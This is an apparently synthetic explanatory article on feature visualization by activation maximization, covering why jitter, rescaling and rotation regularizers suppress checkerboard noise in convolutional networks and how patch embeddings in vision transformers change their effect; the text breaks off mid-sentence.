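# Why jitter-based regularizers fall short when visualizing the features of vision transformers

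## What do activation maximization, jitter and translation equivariance mean?

Activation maximization is a technique for finding out what a part of a trained neural network responds to. Starting from random noise, an optimizer adjusts the pixels of an image until that part activates strongly, while the network stays fixed. A person then looks at the resulting image. The technique gave striking pictures on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), long the standard design for image recognition, once researchers began to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at every step. The same tricks have often given noisy or blocky pictures on vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the image into square patches. One explanation is that these tricks rely on translation equivariance, which convolution has by construction and the transformer lacks.

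### The objective and its targets

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the method its name and its basic form. Write $f(x)$ for the activation of interest as a function of the image $x$, with the network's weights held constant. The problem is then

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x).$$

Erhan and colleagues added the constraint that $x$ have a fixed norm (overall size), since otherwise an optimizer can often raise an activation just by making the pixel values larger. They solved the problem by gradient ascent. Backpropagation gives the gradient of $f$ with respect to every pixel, and the image takes a small step in that direction:

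$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \nabla_x f(x_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This is the machinery of ordinary training, except that the pixels move and the weights do not. A survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), gives the same objective without the norm constraint.

Gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the image that activates a unit most. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images per unit, and most of them led to roughly the same pattern. But their networks had three hidden layers and took small inputs, either handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or natural image patches of 12 by 12. In larger networks, different starting images led to the same pattern much less often.

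The experimenter chooses what $f$ measures. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) sets out the usual choices for a CNN. An intermediate CNN layer outputs a stack of two-dimensional maps, called channels, each of which records how strongly one learned detector responds at each position. A neuron target is a single position in a single channel. A channel target is the whole map, so optimization is meant to increase the detector's response everywhere at once. A class target is the network's final output for one category, such as "goldfish", and activation maximization with this target is called class inversion.

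A classifier computes a raw score for each class (the logit) and then converts the scores into probabilities, so a class visualization can maximize either one. Olah and colleagues got better images from logits. The standard explanation is that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to lower the other classes' scores, which reveals little about the class of interest. They also hypothesized that the conversion step is hard to optimize through.

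### Noise and its remedies

The procedure mostly produces noise when run exactly as written above. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 adjustable numbers, and nothing in the objective favours images that resemble photographs, so the optimizer makes any change that raises $f$. On CNNs, this tends to produce high-frequency patterns, in which brightness and colour change sharply from one pixel to the next. These patterns strongly excite the target but would not appear in a photograph. Olah and colleagues connect them with adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier, and say that nobody fully understands why the patterns form. They think strided convolutions and pooling (both explained below) are an important part of the cause, because these operations create checkerboard patterns in the gradient as it travels back to the pixels.

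Researchers use three main families of methods to reduce this noise. Frequency penalties suppress it directly. The experimenter either subtracts total variation, a term that grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, from the objective, or blurs the image slightly at each step. Because real edges are also high-frequency structure, these penalties weaken them along with the noise.

Transformation robustness is the family at issue here. Before each optimization step the experimenter applies a small random transformation $\tau$ to the image, so that in effect the optimizer maximizes an average,

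$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[f(\tau(x))\big],$$

and a pattern that excites the target only at one exact alignment earns little. Jitter is the case where $\tau$ shifts the image by a random number of pixels; each step then follows a gradient computed at a slightly different alignment of image and network. The recipe of Olah and colleagues pads the image by 16 pixels, jitters it by up to 16, rescales it by at most 5 percent, rotates it by at most 5 degrees, jitters it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding off. They ran 2,560 such steps per image, and found that even small transformations were very effective.

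Learned priors are the strongest of the remedies. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) searched only among images that a second network, the generator, could produce, and obtained pictures that look almost real. However, a viewer can no longer tell what came from the network under study and what came from the generator. For the same reason, clean pictures made with a strong prior are poor evidence about jitter.

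The CNN results also call for caution, because the standard method combines jitter with other techniques, and it is not obvious from the finished images how much jitter contributed. Olah and colleagues also optimized the image through its Fourier coefficients (the strengths of its coarse and fine wave patterns), scaled so that all frequencies had equal energy. They could not settle whether this only speeds up the ascent or also acts as a regularizer, but combining it with random transformations gave better pictures than either did separately.

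According to *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), this dependence on tricks, which are hard to scale to deeper networks, limited the method's adoption. Researchers still use it, however. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) proposed a single framework for CNNs and vision transformers.

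### The convolutional layer

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across its input. At each stop it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. In one dimension, with a filter $w$ of width $k$, a constant $b$ and a stride $s$, the output at position $n$ is

$$y[n] = b + \sum_{m=0}^{k-1} w[m]\, x[sn + m].$$

Dumoulin and Visin (2016) emphasize in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that each output of a convolution depends on only a few inputs, and that a convolution uses the same weights at every position. A filter that has learned to detect a vertical edge therefore detects it anywhere in the image.

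The stride is the distance between neighbouring stops. A 3 by 3 filter on a 5 by 5 input makes nine stops at stride 1, in a 3 by 3 arrangement, and only four at stride 2. The windows overlap whenever the stride is smaller than the filter, so side-by-side windows in this example still share a column of pixels at stride 2. Dumoulin and Visin also describe stride as subsampling, because using stride 2 is equivalent to using stride 1 and discarding every second output along each axis. Pooling layers slide the same way but output the maximum or the average of each window. A typical CNN stacks many such layers, which progressively shrink the maps, and often averages the last maps over all positions before computing the class scores.

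### The vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applies the transformer, an architecture built for translating text, to images with as few changes as possible. The example here is its ViT-B/16 model (the "Base" size with 16-pixel patches), with an input of 224 by 224 pixels.

The first operation cuts the image into non-overlapping squares of $P$ by $P$ pixels. With $P = 16$ there are 14 squares along each side, hence 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which the network flattens into a list $x_p$ and turns into a vector called a token:

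$$z_p = E x_p + b + \mathrm{pos}_p.$$

Here $E$ is a learned matrix shared by all patches, $b$ is a learned constant vector, and $\mathrm{pos}_p$ is the positional embedding, a learned vector that marks where patch $p$ lies. A token in ViT-B/16 also has 768 numbers, but this is a coincidence, since the "Large" model turns the same patch into a token of 1,024 numbers.

Michaeli and Soudry (2025) note in *Alias-Free ViT* that, apart from the positional vector, this patch embedding is algebraically a convolution with filter size $P$ and stride $P$. A vision transformer therefore begins with a convolution whose windows never overlap, and the offset between the image content and the patch grid (the patch phase) determines how an object is divided among tokens.

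The model uses a positional embedding because self-attention doesn't account for the order of its tokens. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues, 2025) describes self-attention as permutation equivariant, meaning that shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. In the original vision transformer, the positional vectors initially contain no information about the two-dimensional layout of the patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the vectors acquire this information during training, after which nearby patches have similar vectors and a row-and-column structure is visible.

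The network adds a class token to the 196 patch tokens. This token doesn't correspond to any patch and starts from a learned value. All 197 tokens then pass through 12 blocks with the same structure. Each block has two parts, and each part adds its output to its input.

Self-attention comes first. From every token the network computes three shorter vectors by learned linear maps: a query, a key and a value. Stacking these into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, with $d$ for the length of a key, the output is

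$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The softmax turns each row of query–key similarities into positive weights that sum to one, so every token receives a weighted average of the values of all tokens. ViT-B/16 runs 12 of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with vectors of length 64. Any patch can therefore influence any other from the first block onward. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already attended to most of the image, while others attended mainly to nearby patches.

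The feed-forward layer comes second and processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to 768. After the last block, the classifier computes the class scores from the class token.

Class targets work unchanged in vision transformers, and channel targets are easy to adapt. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, pick one entry of the vector at a given layer, usually one of the 3,072 inside the feed-forward layer, and maximize its sum over all patches.

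### Equivariance, invariance and inductive bias

Let $T_d$ be the operation that shifts an image, or a map of activations, by $d$ pixels. A function $f$ is translation equivariant if

$$f(T_d x) = T_d f(x)$$

for every shift: move a cat three pixels to the right, and an edge detector's map of the cat moves three pixels to the right. The function is translation invariant if

$$f(T_d x) = f(x),$$

as when a classifier gives "cat" the same score wherever the cat sits. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, treat both as cases of one condition, in which a transformation of the input corresponds to some matching transformation of the output. Under invariance the matching transformation is to do nothing. The same condition covers rotation and rescaling.

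A convolution at stride 1 is equivariant because replacing $x[n]$ with $x[n-d]$ in its formula changes the output to $y[n-d]$, apart from effects at the image border. At stride $s$, this argument holds only when $d$ is a multiple of $s$. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, calls this weaker property periodic-$N$ equivariance and gives an example of equivariance failing for other shifts. Taking the maximum of each successive pair in the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal is first shifted by one place, wrapping around at the ends, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, which is not a shifted version of 0, 1, 0, 1.

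Zhang then measured equivariance in a VGG network, a plain stack of convolutions with five pooling layers. It was exact up to the first subsampling and periodic afterwards, with $N$ doubling at each further pooling. Real CNNs are therefore less equivariant than people often assume, and any account of jitter that assumes perfect equivariance is an idealization even for CNNs.

*Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) defines an inductive bias as whatever leads a learning algorithm to prefer one solution over another independently of the data it observes. The paper attributes two such biases to convolution: locality, because each output depends only on a small neighbourhood, and translation invariance, because the same rule is reused at every position. For a single layer, equivariance is a more exact word than invariance.

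Dosovitskiy and colleagues drew a similar contrast between CNNs and their own vision transformer. A CNN has locality, two-dimensional neighbourhood structure and translation equivariance built into every layer. In the vision transformer, only the feed-forward layers are local and translation equivariant, while self-attention is global. The design uses the image's two-dimensional layout at only two points, when the network cuts the image into patches and when engineers interpolate the positional embeddings to fit a larger image. The model has to learn all other spatial relations from data.

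A vision transformer can evidently learn a good deal from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared a vision transformer (ViT-B/32) with ResNet-50, a CNN that requires a similar amount of computation. The transformer did much worse when trained on a subset of 9 million images, but better on subsets of 90 million or more. They concluded that large-scale training beats inductive bias. This result concerns accuracy, but it shows why a trained network may have a property that its architecture does not build in.

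Shift-based regularizers may fail on vision transformers because transformers lack built-in translation equivariance. Jitter favors an image that excites the target wherever it lands. When a pattern shifts, a convolutional layer produces the same response in a new position, but a transformer isn't guaranteed to. Ghiasi and colleagues reported that standard visualization methods had been less successful on transformers, yet they kept jitter in their own recipe and added other techniques. Researchers also disagree about whether transformers are less equivariant in practice. Michaeli and Soudry describe vision transformers as more sensitive to small shifts than standard CNNs, whereas Gruver and colleagues found that transformers are often more equivariant than CNNs after training.

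## Why does jitter help on convolutional networks?

Jitter works on a CNN because shifting the image by a few pixels disrupts the noise much more than the pattern that a channel has learned to detect. The shifted pattern still excites the same channel, at a slightly different position. Much of the noise depends on exactly how individual pixels line up with the network's strides, and a shift breaks that alignment.

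### Where jitter came from

Later papers credit jitter to Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, whose *Inceptionism* appeared on Google's research blog in June 2015. Two weeks later they released their code with a second post, *DeepDream*. In the notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, each step shifts the image along each axis by a separate random whole number of pixels between −32 and 32, and pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge. The program then computes the gradient, updates the pixels and shifts the image back. It takes ten steps at each of four image sizes, which increase by a factor of 1.4.

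*Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) turned jitter into an explicit regularizer. At every step, it shifted the image horizontally and vertically by amounts drawn uniformly from 0 to $R-1$ pixels. It set $R$ to about a quarter of the cumulative stride of the layer under study, which is the number of input pixels between neighbouring positions in that layer's map. The cumulative stride is 32 for the last layers of AlexNet, an early CNN, so $R$ was 8 and the image moved by at most 7 pixels along each axis.

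In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) reproduced the method with a larger canvas. They optimized an image of 272 by 272 pixels but fed the network only a random 227 by 227 window at each step, which allows 46 positions along each axis. Jitter made the images crisp, but they still had unnatural colours and repeated fragments that never formed whole objects.

How much jitter helped was already uncertain. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared images for AlexNet's "tree frog" class with and without jitter, and found larger and crisper structures with it. Nguyen and colleagues, using a close variant of AlexNet, found that a total variation penalty gave images just as good without jitter as with it. Both groups judged the images by eye, and they used different smoothing methods. Nguyen and colleagues ran 100 iterations of a separate smoothing routine after every gradient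 step, which may have left little noise for jitter to remove. When they used a gradually shrinking blur instead, they credited jitter with making the images sharper.

Lucid, the open-source library behind *Feature Visualization*, used the recipe described earlier, which combines jitter of up to 16 and then 8 pixels with rescaling and rotation. This standard recipe comes from work on GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and has worked less well on deeper networks.

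Lucid's demonstration of transformation robustness uses a much smaller shift. It optimizes a 64-pixel image for one GoogLeNet channel over 2,048 steps, with 2 pixels of padding and only 1 pixel of jitter. The rotations go up to 5 degrees, as in the standard recipe, but the scale factor varies more widely, between about 0.91 and 1.1. Rescaling and rotation must therefore account for much of the effect. The demonstration also uses the Fourier parameterization, which the unregularized comparison turns off, so the transformations alone don't explain the difference between the two images.

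### The averaged objective

Write $J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}[f(\tau(x))]$ for the averaged objective that replaces $f(x)$. For jitter, $\tau$ is a shift $T_d$ by a random number of pixels $d$. If the image wraps round at its edges, the gradient is

$$\nabla J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{d}\big[T_{-d}\,\nabla f(T_d x)\big].$$

Each term of the expectation comes from shifting the image by $d$, computing the gradient there, and shifting the gradient back. The DeepDream notebook does this for one random $d$ at a time. Nobody computes the full expectation, but over many small steps the image accumulates something close to the average gradient.

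Now suppose that $f$ were exactly translation invariant, so that $f(T_d x) = f(x)$ for every image and every shift. Then $J(x) = f(x)$, and the objective has not changed. Differentiating both sides of the invariance condition gives

$$T_{-d}\,\nabla f(T_d x) = \nabla f(x),$$

so the gradient has not changed either. This holds for every single shift and not only on average. An optimizer with jitter would take exactly the same steps as one without it, and jitter would be a waste of time.

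Jitter therefore acts only where invariance fails. Averaging over all possible shifts makes the objective invariant even when $f$ is not, because shifting the image first merely changes the order of the terms in the average. In practice the range is limited. With $R$ consecutive shifts in one dimension, moving the image by one more pixel drops one term from the average and adds another:

$$J(T_1 x) - J(x) = \frac{1}{R}\big[f(T_R x) - f(x)\big].$$

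The difference shrinks as $R$ grows, and it is zero if $f$ repeats every $R$ pixels. This case matters for CNNs because Zhang found this kind of periodic equivariance after each subsampling layer. If a map is equivariant to shifts of $N$ pixels, its sum over all positions repeats every $N$ pixels (ignoring border effects), so $N$ shifts along each axis are enough to remove all dependence on alignment. For a layer with a cumulative stride of 32, DeepDream's range of −32 to 32 covers every alignment about twice. Mahendran and Vedaldi's range covers a quarter of them per axis.

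Jitter helps only when the objective is nearly invariant to shifts of the patterns of interest and far from invariant to shifts of the noise. If the objective were perfectly invariant to all shifts, jitter would have no effect, so translation equivariance alone doesn't explain why it helps.

### The checkerboard in the gradient

Strided layers produce noise of this kind, and a very small example is enough to show how. Take a one-dimensional image and a filter of width 3 whose weights are all 1, applied at stride 2:

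$$y[n] = x[2n] + x[2n+1] + x[2n+2].$$

Let $f$ be the sum of all the outputs. Pixel 2 belongs to the window over pixels 0, 1 and 2 and also to the window over pixels 2, 3 and 4. Pixel 3 belongs only to the window over pixels 2, 3 and 4. Away from the borders, every even pixel lies in two windows and every odd pixel in one, so the gradient reads

$$2,\ 1,\ 2,\ 1,\ 2,\ 1,\ \ldots$$

The filter weights all pixels equally, so the alternation in the gradient comes entirely from the stride. Without jitter, this alternation accumulates in the image. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$, the even pixels have gained $2\eta t$ and the odd pixels $\eta t$, and the image has stripes one pixel wide.

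If we shift the image by one pixel, compute the gradient and shift it back, the gradient becomes 1, 2, 1, 2. Averaging over the two offsets gives 1.5 everywhere. In general, each pixel is multiplied by each filter weight exactly once over $s$ consecutive offsets, so the average gradient is the sum of the weights divided by $s$, which here is 3/2.

Random sampling makes the cancellation imperfect. Each step changes the difference between neighbouring pixels by $\eta$, up or down, so after $t$ steps the typical difference is about $\eta\sqrt{t}$, compared with $\eta t$ without jitter. Over the 2,560 steps of the Lucid recipe, jitter therefore makes the stripes roughly 50 times weaker.

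In two dimensions the unevenness multiplies. One row of the gradient is 4, 2, 4, 2 and the next is 2, 1, 2, 1, so the largest values are four times the smallest. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, trace the pattern to the operation that carries a gradient backwards through a convolution. Image generators use the same operation, called transposed convolution, to enlarge small maps, and it leaves checkerboards there too. Stacking several such layers often makes the checkerboards worse and adds artifacts at coarser scales.

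Making the filter width divisible by the stride does not solve the problem, because learned weights are rarely equal. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2 by 2 filter at stride 2 with three weights of 1 and one of −1. Every pixel lies in exactly one window, yet the gradient is still a regular grid, with −1 at every second pixel of every second row and 1 everywhere else. Averaging over the four possible offsets gives 0.5 at every pixel. A more uneven case occurs in the widely used ResNet34 and ResNet50, which contain convolutions of width 1 at stride 2. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that such a layer passes gradient to only a quarter of its input pixels, always the same ones.

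To get smoother saliency maps (maps of which parts of an image or of a hidden layer influence the output), Herdt and colleagues averaged the gradient directly. At each downsampling layer except the first, they made four copies of the gradient, rolled them by 0 or 1 pixel along each axis and took the mean. This removed the checkerboard noise. Applying the same averaging to the forward pass lowered accuracy from 73.3 to 53.3 percent for ResNet34 and from 76.2 to 73.0 percent for ResNet50, because averaging shifted copies also blurs the feature maps that later layers depend on. Jitter at the input avoids this loss because each step runs the original network on a shifted image.

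Max pooling produces less regular noise. It passes the gradient only to the largest value in each window, so the pixels that receive a gradient depend on the image. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced the gradient back through a ResNet50 and found that its high-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling layer. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, which suggests that the cause is the architecture rather than training. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the effect. They also filtered high frequencies out of the gradient to improve saliency maps, and this helped a vision transformer less than it helped the convolutional networks. They suspect that another mechanism is at work in transformers.

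The most direct evidence on jitter itself is a pair of DeepDream images from Odena and colleagues. The artifacts were severe when the network stayed at a fixed position and milder when it moved to a new position at each step. Odena and colleagues attribute the less organized part of the noise to max pooling. They say only that jitter cancels some of the checkerboard, and they list other features of DeepDream that probably help, such as optimizing many features and several scales at once. Mahendran and Vedaldi had already offered a similar explanation, that jitter makes up for the heavy downsampling in a CNN's early layers by interpolating between pixels in the backward pass.

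### Which patterns survive a shift

Jitter cancels stripes in the gradient and also changes how much each pattern increases the objective. If it only cancelled stripes, blurring the gradient would work just as well. But blurring only slows the growth of high frequencies, and as *Feature Visualization* notes, they still form wherever the gradient consistently pushes for them.

The width-3 filter shows this too. The table gives its output for three repeating patterns with the same mean squared brightness, so none gains an advantage from larger pixel values.

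| Pattern | Output at the original alignment | Output after a one-pixel shift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Stripes: 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Mixture: 1.26, 0.63, 1.26, 0.63 | 3.16 | 2.53 | 2.85 |

The mixture is the best possible image at a fixed alignment. It does about 5 percent better than the uniform image by adding stripes that match the stride. Under jitter, the uniform image does better, because the stripes gain as much at one alignment as they lose at the other.

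A real network is far from linear, but jitter still requires the wanted pattern to keep its activation under the shifts while the noise loses activation. If the wanted pattern also loses activation when it moves, averaging penalizes it along with the noise, and the optimizer may produce something weaker and vaguer.

Convolution goes a long way towards keeping the target's response the same when jitter shifts the image. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, and a channel target sums the responses across positions, so the pattern's location hardly matters. This is guaranteed only for shifts that are multiples of the cumulative stride. For other shifts, a CNN relies on overlapping windows and whatever tolerance it has learned, and the resulting tolerance has to be measured.

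### Rotation and rescaling

Convolution gives no comparable guarantee for rotation or scale. A filter for vertical edges does not become a filter for tilted edges when the image tilts. If a channel still responds to a slightly rotated or enlarged version of the pattern that activates it most, it learned that tolerance in training.

CNNs do learn some tolerance to changes in scale. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, looked for channels in ResNet18, a small CNN, that respond about equally to a pattern at two different sizes. About 18 percent of the channels in two of the network's blocks met the criteria, compared with about 9 and 1.5 percent in two earlier blocks and none in the other blocks tested. The test was demanding because one criterion involved doubling the image's size, whereas the Lucid recipe changes the scale by at most 5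 percent. A channel can therefore fail the test and still tolerate the changes that visualization requires. The test also used optimized images, so it is not independent evidence about how well such images can be made.

A network can also handle rotation by learning several copies of a detector, each tuned to a different angle. This does not help a visualization that targets only one copy, because rotating the image moves the response to another channel.

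Rescaling has a second effect that doesn't depend on the network at all. Jitter by whole pixels moves brightness values around without changing them. Rescaling puts most of the new pixels between old ones, so the program has to interpolate. With linear interpolation, a new pixel that lies a fraction $a$ of the way from one old pixel to the next gets the value

$$(1-a)\,x[i] + a\,x[i+1].$$

Interpolating between neighboring pixels with weights $1-a$ and $a$ multiplies one-pixel stripes of 1 and −1 by $1-2a$. The stripes are intact at $a = 0$, half as strong at $a = 0.25$ and gone at $a = 0.5$, after which they return with the opposite sign. If the scale changes by 5 percent, $a$ runs through its whole range about every 20 pixels, so the stripes fade, vanish and reverse many times across a 224-pixel image. Gradual changes in brightness stay almost the same. Rotation has the same effect when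 the program interpolates smoothly, and backpropagation smooths the gradient in a similar way before it reaches the pixels.

Rescaling is therefore partly a frequency penalty. Odena and colleagues had trouble making bilinear interpolation (the two-dimensional version of the formula above) work in image generators, and suspected that it resisted high-frequency features too strongly. Because rescaling also smooths the image in the Lucid recipe, a clean image does not by itself prove that the network tolerates rotation or changes of scale.

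### When the shift is too large

A pattern most easily loses its activation under jitter when the target is a neuron, meaning a single position in a channel. Even in a perfectly equivariant network, shifting the image moves the response from the chosen neuron towards its neighbours. Jittering a neuron target therefore amounts to maximizing the average activation over a patch of neighbouring neurons, and the resulting image may not excite the chosen one very much.

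Longon ran into this problem with ResNet18. Longon needed images that strongly activated the centre neuron of each channel, and strong jitter made that unreliable. The study therefore used no jitter in blocks 1.1 and 2.0, shifts of up to 4 pixels for part of block 2.1 and all of block 3.0, and the default of 16 in the remaining blocks. The second shift in the recipe was always half the first. Longon accepted somewhat less interpretable images in exchange for more accurate activations.

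The network's strides suggest why the early layers caused trouble. In the first stage of ResNet18, neighbouring positions are 4 input pixels apart, so a shift of 16 pixels moves a pattern four positions away from the centre neuron. In the third stage the spacing is 16 pixels, so the same shift moves the pattern by one position. Mahendran and Vedaldi's rule of a quarter of the stride leads to similar choices. At a stride of 4 it gives $R = 1$, which means no jitter.

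## What does cutting an image into patches change for jitter, scaling and rotation?

A CNN builds up its stride over many layers, whereas a vision transformer applies its full stride in the first. The patch embedding of ViT-B/16 moves 16 pixels at a time with windows that don't overlap, so shifting the image by one pixel moves a strip of pixels from every patch into the next. Most of the consequences for jitter can be derived from the formula for a token. These derivations show only what the architecture guarantees, and a trained network may well tolerate other shifts too.

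### Whole-patch and part-patch shifts

Take a one-dimensional image with patches of $P$ pixels, and let pixels that leave at one end return at the other. Every shift $d$ splits into a whole number of patches and a remainder:

$$d = qP + r, \qquad 0 \le r < P.$$

When $r = 0$, each patch receives the pixels that another patch held. A network without positional embeddings would compute the same tokens in a different order. Shuffling the tokens only shuffles the outputs of self-attention, so every later activation would move with its token. A channel target that sums over all patches would not change. The class scores would not change either, because the class token attends to the other tokens as an unordered set.

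A shift that isn't a multiple of the patch size $P$ changes the patch phase, and no reordering of the old tokens produces the new ones. With $P = 4$, the signal 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 gives the patches 0000 and 1111. After a shift by one pixel, the patches are 1000 and 0111, neither of which existed before. A patch stays the same only where the image is flat or repeats.

Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023) proved in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* that, in general, the tokens repeat with a period of one patch length, up to reordering. An image therefore has $P$ token representations along each axis, or 256 in all for 16-pixel patches and 1,024 for 32-pixel patches. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, defines the patch phase as the same pair of offsets and treats it as a separate source of error from the downsampling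 in CNNs. The two differ only in degree, since the patch embedding is itself a strided convolution.

An attack on trained networks shows that a pattern's position relative to the patch grid matters. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, optimized a 16-pixel square of noise, aligned with the patch grid, until it made a network misclassify an image. They then moved the square and counted how often it still worked. On DeiT-small, a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, the attack succeeded in 0.27 percent of cases after a move of one pixel, but in 8.43 percent after a move of 16. On the smaller DeiT-tiny, the figures were 2.54 and 29.15 percent. On ResNet-50, the rate stayed below half a percent at every distance tested.

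This result matters for visualization because jitter should suppress patterns like the square. In DeiT, the square's effect depends so closely on its alignment with the patch grid that a one-pixel shift nearly eliminates it. Jitter should therefore help in transformers too, at least against this sort of noise.

### Positional embeddings and borders

Absolute positional embeddings break the symmetry even for whole-patch shifts. After the content moves by $q$ patches, the token at position $p$ is

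$$E x_{p-q} + b + \mathrm{pos}_p,$$

whereas a mere reordering would have given $E x_{p-q} + b + \mathrm{pos}_{p-q}$. The two differ by $\mathrm{pos}_p - \mathrm{pos}_{p-q}$. Because training makes the vectors of nearby patches similar, a move of one patch should usually disturb the tokens less than a move across the image.

The practical effect can be small. *What DINO saw* (2026) shifted images with wraparound, computed features with DINOv2 (a vision transformer trained without labels), shifted the features back and fed them to a linear classifier that labels the regions of an image. Shifting lowered DINOv2's score from 0.762 to 0.760, where 1 is perfect. A version without positional encoding stayed at 0.757. According to the paper, DINOv2 lost little because the classifier had learned to ignore most of the positional information. Class scores and single channels might be more sensitive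 to shifts.

Some transformers use relative positions instead, adding a term to each query–key similarity that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. Michaeli and Soudry say that this preserves equivariance to shifts by whole tokens but not by pixels. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Soselia and colleagues, 2023) lists relative position terms among the parts that break equivariance. The disagreement appears to come from the borders. If tokens wrap around, one that moves from the last place to the first ends up far from its old neighbours. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues fix this by measuring distances as if the positions formed a circle.

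Borders also matter for jitter. DeepDream wraps the image, but many other recipes cut a moving window out of a larger canvas, so each shift brings in some new pixels and drops others. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested a CNN built to be fully consistent under wrap-around shifts. For about one image in ten, they could still change its output by moving the cropping window one pixel in a direction they chose. The derivations for wrapped images therefore hold only approximately for cropped ones.

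### How many patch phases jitter covers

Jitter of up to $j$ pixels in either direction allows $2j+1$ shifts along each axis. Shifts that differ by a multiple of $P$ give the same phase, so the number of phases covered is

$$\min(2j+1,\,P)^2.$$

| Jitter | 16-pixel patches | 32-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 pixel | 9 of 256 | 9 of 1,024 |
| ±4 pixels | 81 of 256 | 81 of 1,024 |
| ±8 pixels | 256 of 256 | 289 of 1,024 |
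| ±16 pixels | 256 of 256 | 1,024 of 1,024 |

A jitter range that is wide enough for one model can thus be too narrow for another. Mahendran and Vedaldi's rule of a quarter of the stride would cover only one phase in 16 at either patch size. The standard Lucid recipe, which jitters by 16 and then 8 pixels, covers every phase at both patch sizes, so incomplete coverage can't explain a failure of the full recipe.

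Even when jitter can reach every phase, it may sample each one only a few times. If 2,560 steps draw phases at random with equal probability, each phase of a 16-pixel grid comes up ten times on average. For a 32-pixel grid, the average is only 2.5, and about 8 percent of phases never come up. An optimizer may not need every phase, though, since patches at neighbouring phases share most of their pixels. In Ercan's image segmentation tests, averaging a network's outputs over more than four evenly spaced phases brought almost no further gain.

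Shifts larger than a patch add no new alignments between the image and the patch grid. They move the same content to tokens with different positional embeddings, so averaging over them favours patterns that work at many places in the image. This suits objectives that use a class score or a sum over patches. If the target is a single token, these shifts move the response to another token, much as they would move it away from a single target position in a CNN channel.

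Some image-generation methods use shifts of this size. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) optimizes images against CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, using a version with 32-pixel patches. It describes random shifts and pixel noise as crucial, but not sufficient unless the image is also built from several resolutions at once. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) reports that Direct Ascent Synthesis shifts the image by up to 56 pixels. On a 32-pixel grid, this is one and three-quarter patches, enough to cover every phase at least three times along each axis.

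### The gradient inside one patch

Let $g_p$ be the gradient of the objective with respect to the token $z_p$. Since $z_p = E x_p + b + \mathrm{pos}_p$, the chain rule gives the gradient for the pixels of that patch as

$$\nabla_{x_p} f = E^{\top} g_p.$$

Each row of $E$ is a small colour picture the size of a patch. ViT-B/16 has 768 of them, and the update to a patch is always a sum of these pictures weighted by $g_p$. Neighbouring patches use the same pictures with different weights.

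Each pixel belongs to only one patch, so $g_p$ alone determines the update to the last column of one patch, and $g_{p+1}$ alone determines the update to the first column of the next. Nothing in the patch embedding makes these updates match at the border, so any match must come from later layers, through attention and the positional embeddings. In the first layer of ResNet-50, by comparison, a filter 7 pixels wide moves 2 pixels at a time, so every pixel away from the image edges lies in 9 to 16 windows.

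Layer normalization can sharpen the differences between patches. Inside every block, it divides each token by the standard deviation of that token's own entries, and it divides the gradient by the same number during backpropagation. Two neighbouring patches can therefore get updates of quite different strength. *Representation in Vision Transformers and Attentionless Models*, a blog post on reconstructing images from hidden layers, links the patchwork look of many reconstructions to layer normalization.

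To see what jitter can do about the grid, consider the simplest case, where $g_p$ is the same vector $g$ for every patch. The gradient is then a single tile, $E^{\top} g$, repeated across the image. This is the transformer's counterpart of the checkerboard pattern from a strided convolution, but it repeats every 16 or 32 pixels instead of every 2.

Averaging over all $P$ offsets per axis turns the tile into a uniform colour. Averaging over fewer offsets only blurs it. A brightness wave that repeats once per patch keeps the fraction

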